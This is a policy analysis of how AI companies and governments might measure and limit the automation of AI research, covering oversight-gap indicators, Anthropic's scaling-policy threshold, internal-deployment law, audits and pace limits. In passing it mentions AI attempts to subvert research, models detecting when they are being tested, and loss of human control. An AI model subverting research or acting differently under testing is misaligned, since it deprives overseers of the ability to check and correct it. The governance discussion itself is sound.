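*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 indicators. Some track how much of the research AI does, some track the pace of AI progress, and others track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets. This gap can grow even if people do as much checking as before. For example, if reviewers can check 100 changes a week and AI's output rises from 100 changes a week to 300, two-thirds of the changes go unreviewed.

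The table shows some of the main indicators.

| Indicator | What it could reveal | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | AI could take over more of the research | Companies and outside testers |
| Compute needed to reach a given score | Software progress is speeding up | Companies; outsiders can estimate it |
| Share of compute that runs AI inside the company | AI is doing more of the work | Companies; outsiders can estimate it |
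| Compute's share of research spending | Machines are replacing staff | Companies |
| Number of researchers | Fewer people are doing or checking the research | Companies; outsiders can estimate it |
| AI's part in major research decisions | People are giving up control of the direction | Companies |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | The work needs closer checking | Companies |
| Actions AI may take without approval | The company trusts AI to act alone | Companies |

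Test scores are the easiest of these to collect, but they leave out much of the messy work of a real laboratory. A test also can't measure further progress once models reach full marks, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. A more informative experiment compares AI working alone with people working alone and with mixed teams. If mixed teams no longer did better than AI alone, people would no longer be adding much to that kind of task.

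Most of the other indicators have more than one explanation. Compute's share of spending, for example, rises both when AI replaces researchers and when a company buys more chips for experiments. A combination of indicators is harder to dismiss. If AI takes part in more of the major decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work, a company has reason to worry whatever the cause.

Chan and colleagues also want data that would improve estimates of r, the returns to research effort. Companies would report how they divide research spending between staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu had to guess part of that division. Ord would add the generation time, which is the length of one round of improvement, because it limits how explosive growth can be. A company that cut this from six months to six weeks could complete more than four times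 as many rounds a year, which would be a warning even if each round brought no more improvement than before.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that none of these indicators has a threshold for when automation has gone too far. Counting defects that slipped past reviewers, for example, shows a problem only after it has happened. The paper proposes that companies commit in advance to continuing development only if the people responsible can show that they understand what they are building. This would tie the pace of research to human understanding, which is the proposal's purpose but also its drawback. Someone would still have to decide how much understanding is enough.

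### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets a numerical threshold for automated research. The threshold is met if AI can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

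The second test matters because research could speed up a lot before AI does all of it. METR criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for missing that possibility.

Doubling the speed of progress is a demanding standard. Suppose compute and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the speed means fitting two normal years of progress into one, so the combined gain has to be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. If compute still grows threefold, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably not be enough. Anthropic clarified the standard's wording in April after readers found the original unclear.

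The new pace must also be double the fastest pace the company sustained for at least three model generations before AI contributed much to research. Otherwise, an ordinary recovery from a slow period could look like an acceleration.

#### Had Anthropic crossed it?

According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public position in August 2026 was that AI had not yet doubled the pace of the company's research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company had no plans to release a more powerful internal model, but it was not slowing development in general.

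In its November review, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra wrote the next day that the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) uses the filings for Anthropic's share sale to trace how the company changed its position within days. An early version of the prospectus warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. An amended version on 10 November said the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

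Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. METR (2026) also thought that Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI research. The determination therefore seems to depend on the acceleration test, which Anthropic can meet by either observing or expecting a doubling. A warning issued only after the full effect showed up in released models would come late. But outsiders can't check an expectation, and the company both forms it and decides whether it has met the threshold.

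METR estimated the acceleration at close to twofold, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions, so measurement alone would not have settled whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The dispute over how much of the speed-up comes from AI matters less here, because the policy requires only that a substantial contribution be plausible, and even by Tadepalli's lower estimate AI accounts for 44 percent.

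#### What crossing it changes

An earlier version of the policy committed Anthropic to stop training at a threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

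GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that reaching the automated-research threshold now commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap. These include keeping central logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. Anthropic also plans ambitious research into protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers, and progress reports for outside experts to review. Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public targets, not hard commitments.

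The policy recommends more for the industry as a whole, including that each developer be able to make a strong case that even a malicious insider, including the chief executive, could not use its AI to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic won't promise to meet these standards if its rivals don't. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. This is a serious argument, but every leading company can use it, and if they all do, crossing a threshold won't slow any of them down.

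In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects laboratories to change or ignore a threshold whenever crossing it seems harmless. Anthropic did acknowledge crossing this one. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company then paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security could keep up.

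That pause limits what customers can do with the most powerful models, but it does not by itself slow the feedback loop, which runs on models the company uses internally. It might even speed the loop up slightly if chips that would have served customers go to research instead.

#### Other companies' thresholds

OpenAI and Google DeepMind set different thresholds in 2025 for AI's contribution to AI research. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined a "high" level as AI that helped each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. Its "critical" level required fully automated research, which OpenAI would recognise either by a superhuman AI research scientist or by new generations of models taking a fifth as long as in 2024, with that pace lasting several months.

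The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had one capability level for AI that had substantially accelerated AI progress, and another for AI that could do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at a similar cost.

A twofold acceleration would therefore meet Anthropic's test but fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold one, while Google DeepMind would have to decide whether it was substantial. The thresholds can also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, though it still listed the July version as current in early December. A government that wanted to act when a company crossed its threshold would first have to choose which company's threshold to use and settle on a specific wording.

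### What the law reaches

Laws usually regulate products when a company puts them on the market. AI that does AI research may never go on the market, and a version used inside the company can be more dangerous than a released one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that companies often use internal versions that comply with any request, and that these systems may be able to change company code or start training runs. Internal systems also have no customers who could notice when something goes wrong.

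Kwon and Casper compared two American state laws, the European Union's rules and a proposed federal law as they stood in January 2026.

| Law | Does it cover internal use? | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but key terms such as "extensively" are undefined | Confidential risk summaries every quarter; incident reports within 15 days | Nobody independent checks the summaries |
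| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined terms | The same summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; developers must register | No independent check and no protection for whistleblowers |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Apparently, when a company puts a system into service for its own use | A general safety framework and reports of serious incidents | Detailed reports on a model are due only when it goes on the market |
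| Federal AI Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Regulators could enforce it only after release | Access to code, data and models on request | Regulators must already know where to look |

The European rules exempt systems that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. Kwon and Casper consider this exemption narrow, and an AI agent that also did ordinary engineering would presumably not qualify. But a company could argue that a system built solely to do AI research does qualify, and that kind of system could start an intelligence explosion.

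All of these laws also assume that a system stays the same for a while after someone assesses it. But companies can update internal systems continuously, because no customer depends on a stable version. Under the European code, a developer has to reassess a model after a material change in its capabilities, but the developer decides which changes are material. The state laws don't define which changes require a new disclosure between the regular reports.

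Those reporting schedules are reasonable today but would be slow in an explosion. If progress became ten times as fast, a quarter would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now. The 15 days California allows for reporting an incident would bring five months' worth, and New York's 72 hours a month's worth.

A more basic problem is that the laws don't require companies to report the right information. According to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify any indicators. A company could probably comply without telling a regulator that its progress had doubled in speed. Anthropic's statement that it had met its threshold appeared in a document for investors. A company that wasn't selling shares to the public would not have had to file one.

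### The White House accord and the Manchester Compact

The main American measure so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 (described by the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?*, 2026). The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so the accord is not specifically about an intelligence explosion.

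Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards.

The accord could give outsiders regular access to companies that have so far decided for themselves how much to disclose. That will depend on what the auditors can see and publish. An auditor who checked only whether a company followed its own procedures might not notice that the company's research was accelerating.

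*We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's call for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

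The proposal addresses the feedback loop more directly than the American accord does, but it is much further from taking effect. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law. That might avoid conflicts with other countries' rules, but British companies and laboratories could wait a long time for binding duties, since G20 members would have to agree on the principles and then pass laws to apply them.

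EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing a policy framework on the speed of AI development, because rules against releasing dangerous models may not be enough.

### Stronger measures and the case against them

#### Mandatory reporting

Chan and colleagues want governments to require standard reports on AI research from companies at the frontier, or from those whose AI passes some threshold of research ability. The reports would cover how much of the research is automated, how fast it is progressing, how the companies oversee internal systems, and any incidents.

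Companies could object, as Anthropic did over METR's assessment, that publishing the details would help their rivals. Helping a careless rival makes everyone less safe. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* therefore suggests that companies report the most sensitive indicators to governments confidentially, possibly combined into industry-wide figures.

Industry-wide averages would protect companies' secrets but could hide the event that governments are looking for. Suppose six companies report, and one doubles its pace of progress while the other five stay the same. The average rises by only about 17 percent, which could pass for noise. Public evidence from Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggests that something close to this happened in 2026. Governments would therefore need each company's figures, even if they published only the average.

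Companies' reports can also become misleading once regulators base decisions on them. If regulators treated AI doing half of the research as a warning sign, a company could stay below that threshold by counting more of the work as "supervised by people". Using several indicators would reduce this problem, but regulators would also need someone to check the numbers.

#### Outside auditors

Independent experts could test AI systems before companies use them internally, or work permanently inside the companies. Chan and colleagues point to the American nuclear regulator, which stations inspectors at power plants, and to the government agency that supervises national banks.

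METR's work at Anthropic gives an idea of the effort this would take. It used about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. Repeating it every quarter at six companies would take 660 person-weeks a year, or roughly 14 full-time people. A government could easily afford that many but might struggle to hire them, because the companies want people with the same skills.

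Access would be a bigger difficulty. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they hid. An auditor with a legal right of access would not have to worry about being invited back. A regulator could see the private findings in full, while the public saw a shorter version.

Companies would reasonably fear leaks, since the auditors would know secrets that other companies and foreign governments would pay a lot for. Auditors who spend years inside a company may also come to share its views. And a favourable audit could make people complacent about risks that the auditors didn't test for.

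Testing every new version before internal use might not be practical. If the tests took two weeks and the company updated its research agents weekly, the auditors would always be examining an outdated version. It would probably make more sense to inspect how a company decides to give AI more work or freedom, and to require a full test only after a large gain in ability.

Voluntary arrangements can also fail simply because nobody uses them. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the August risk report but had not done so.

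#### Limits on the pace

Reports and audits provide information but don't slow AI progress. Ord mentions several restrictions that would, including a limit on how much capabilities may increase each month, mandatory pauses at certain capability levels, and bans on some forms of recursive self-improvement. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments prepare ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres, and perhaps require companies to run some automated research on networks with no outside connection.

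A monthly limit would give safety researchers and institutions a predictable amount of time, but no existing measure of capability is precise enough to enforce it. If a rule capped progress at 1.5 times its pace before October 2025, METR's main estimate of 1.9 would put Anthropic in breach, while the estimate of 1.4, which includes other developers' models, would not. A court would have to choose between two reasonable calculations from much the same data.

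Pausing at fixed levels of ability doesn't require measuring how fast AI is improving, but somebody must still decide what a model can do. A developer would also have an incentive to make its models look weaker than they are.

Slower progress delays benefits. Suppose automation would let AI progress run at ten times today's pace, but a limit holds it to twice today's pace. Advances that would take ten years at today's pace would then take five years instead of one. A treatment that depended on the last of those advances would arrive four years later, and some patients would die in that time. The harm might be smaller, because drugs need clinical trials however quickly AI develops. If the limit prevented a loss of control, that benefit would far outweigh the harm from the delay, but nobody can calculate how likely the limit is to prevent one.

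Governments could also misuse the power to slow research by holding back every company except a favoured one, a risk Chan and colleagues describe. This risk is greatest if officials can pause individual workloads without explaining why. A rule that applies equally to every company above a published threshold, with a right to appeal, would be harder to abuse but slower to use in an emergency.

Slowing the companies down without limiting the government's own use of AI would leave part of the danger in place. Chan and colleagues suggest making government AI systems follow the law, publishing key information about how officials have set them up, and giving citizens access to AI that could help them detect and challenge abuses.

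Companies could in theory agree among themselves to slow down, without giving the state new power, but competition law makes this risky. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

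Antitrust law has a sensible purpose here, because an agreement between companies to develop products more slowly can also keep prices high and new competitors out. *AI & Antitrust* (US Chamber of Commerce, 2026) reports that most of the competition experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A limit set by law would largely avoid the problem, since each company would be obeying the government rather than an agreement with its rivals.

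#### International agreement

A national limit does not bind foreign rivals. Suppose a country's leading company is six months ahead of a foreign competitor and must keep to today's pace, while the competitor speeds up to twice that pace. The competitor catches up in six months and then pulls ahead. People who think the first country to have an intelligence explosion would gain a decisive advantage see this as a strong argument against any limit that applies in only one country.

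The argument is weaker if the main danger is losing control of the AI, because a country that slows down still gains time to make its own systems safe. It is also weaker if the competitor mostly copies the leader, because the competitor would then slow down too. Neither point weakens the argument much if the competitor can automate its own research.

The alternative is for countries to slow down together. Each would need to be confident, through verification, that the others were slowing down too. Anthropic has put a similar condition on some of its own commitments. It aims to meet its stricter industry-wide standards if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so.

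A limit on a software-driven explosion would be especially hard to verify. Inspectors can count chips and look for new data centres, but in this scenario a country would speed up by switching chips it already had from serving customers to running automated researchers. Inspectors would need to know what a data centre's chips were being used for. Few governments would want to give foreign inspectors that information, partly because the same chips might do military work.

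Chan and colleagues recommend developing verification methods before there is an agreement to verify, and discuss what states might do if they can't reach one. They cite several works on both subjects, including *AI 2040: Plan A* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project. One option is for a state to make clear in advance whether and how it would deter a rival from rapidly expanding automated research. Clear warnings might prevent a reckless race, but they would be dangerous if the state misread its rival's actions. For example, a rival that moved compute from customers to research for ordinary commercial reasons could look as if it were starting an intelligence explosion.

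Countries could also take smaller steps that would not require either side to slow down. They could tell one another about serious AI incidents, agree on which early signs to report, and hold war games to find out how their officials would react to an apparent intelligence explosion. A dishonest government could still hide its most important research. But officials who had already compared indicators and practised a response would be less likely to mistake an ordinary change at a data centre for an attempt to gain a decisive lead.
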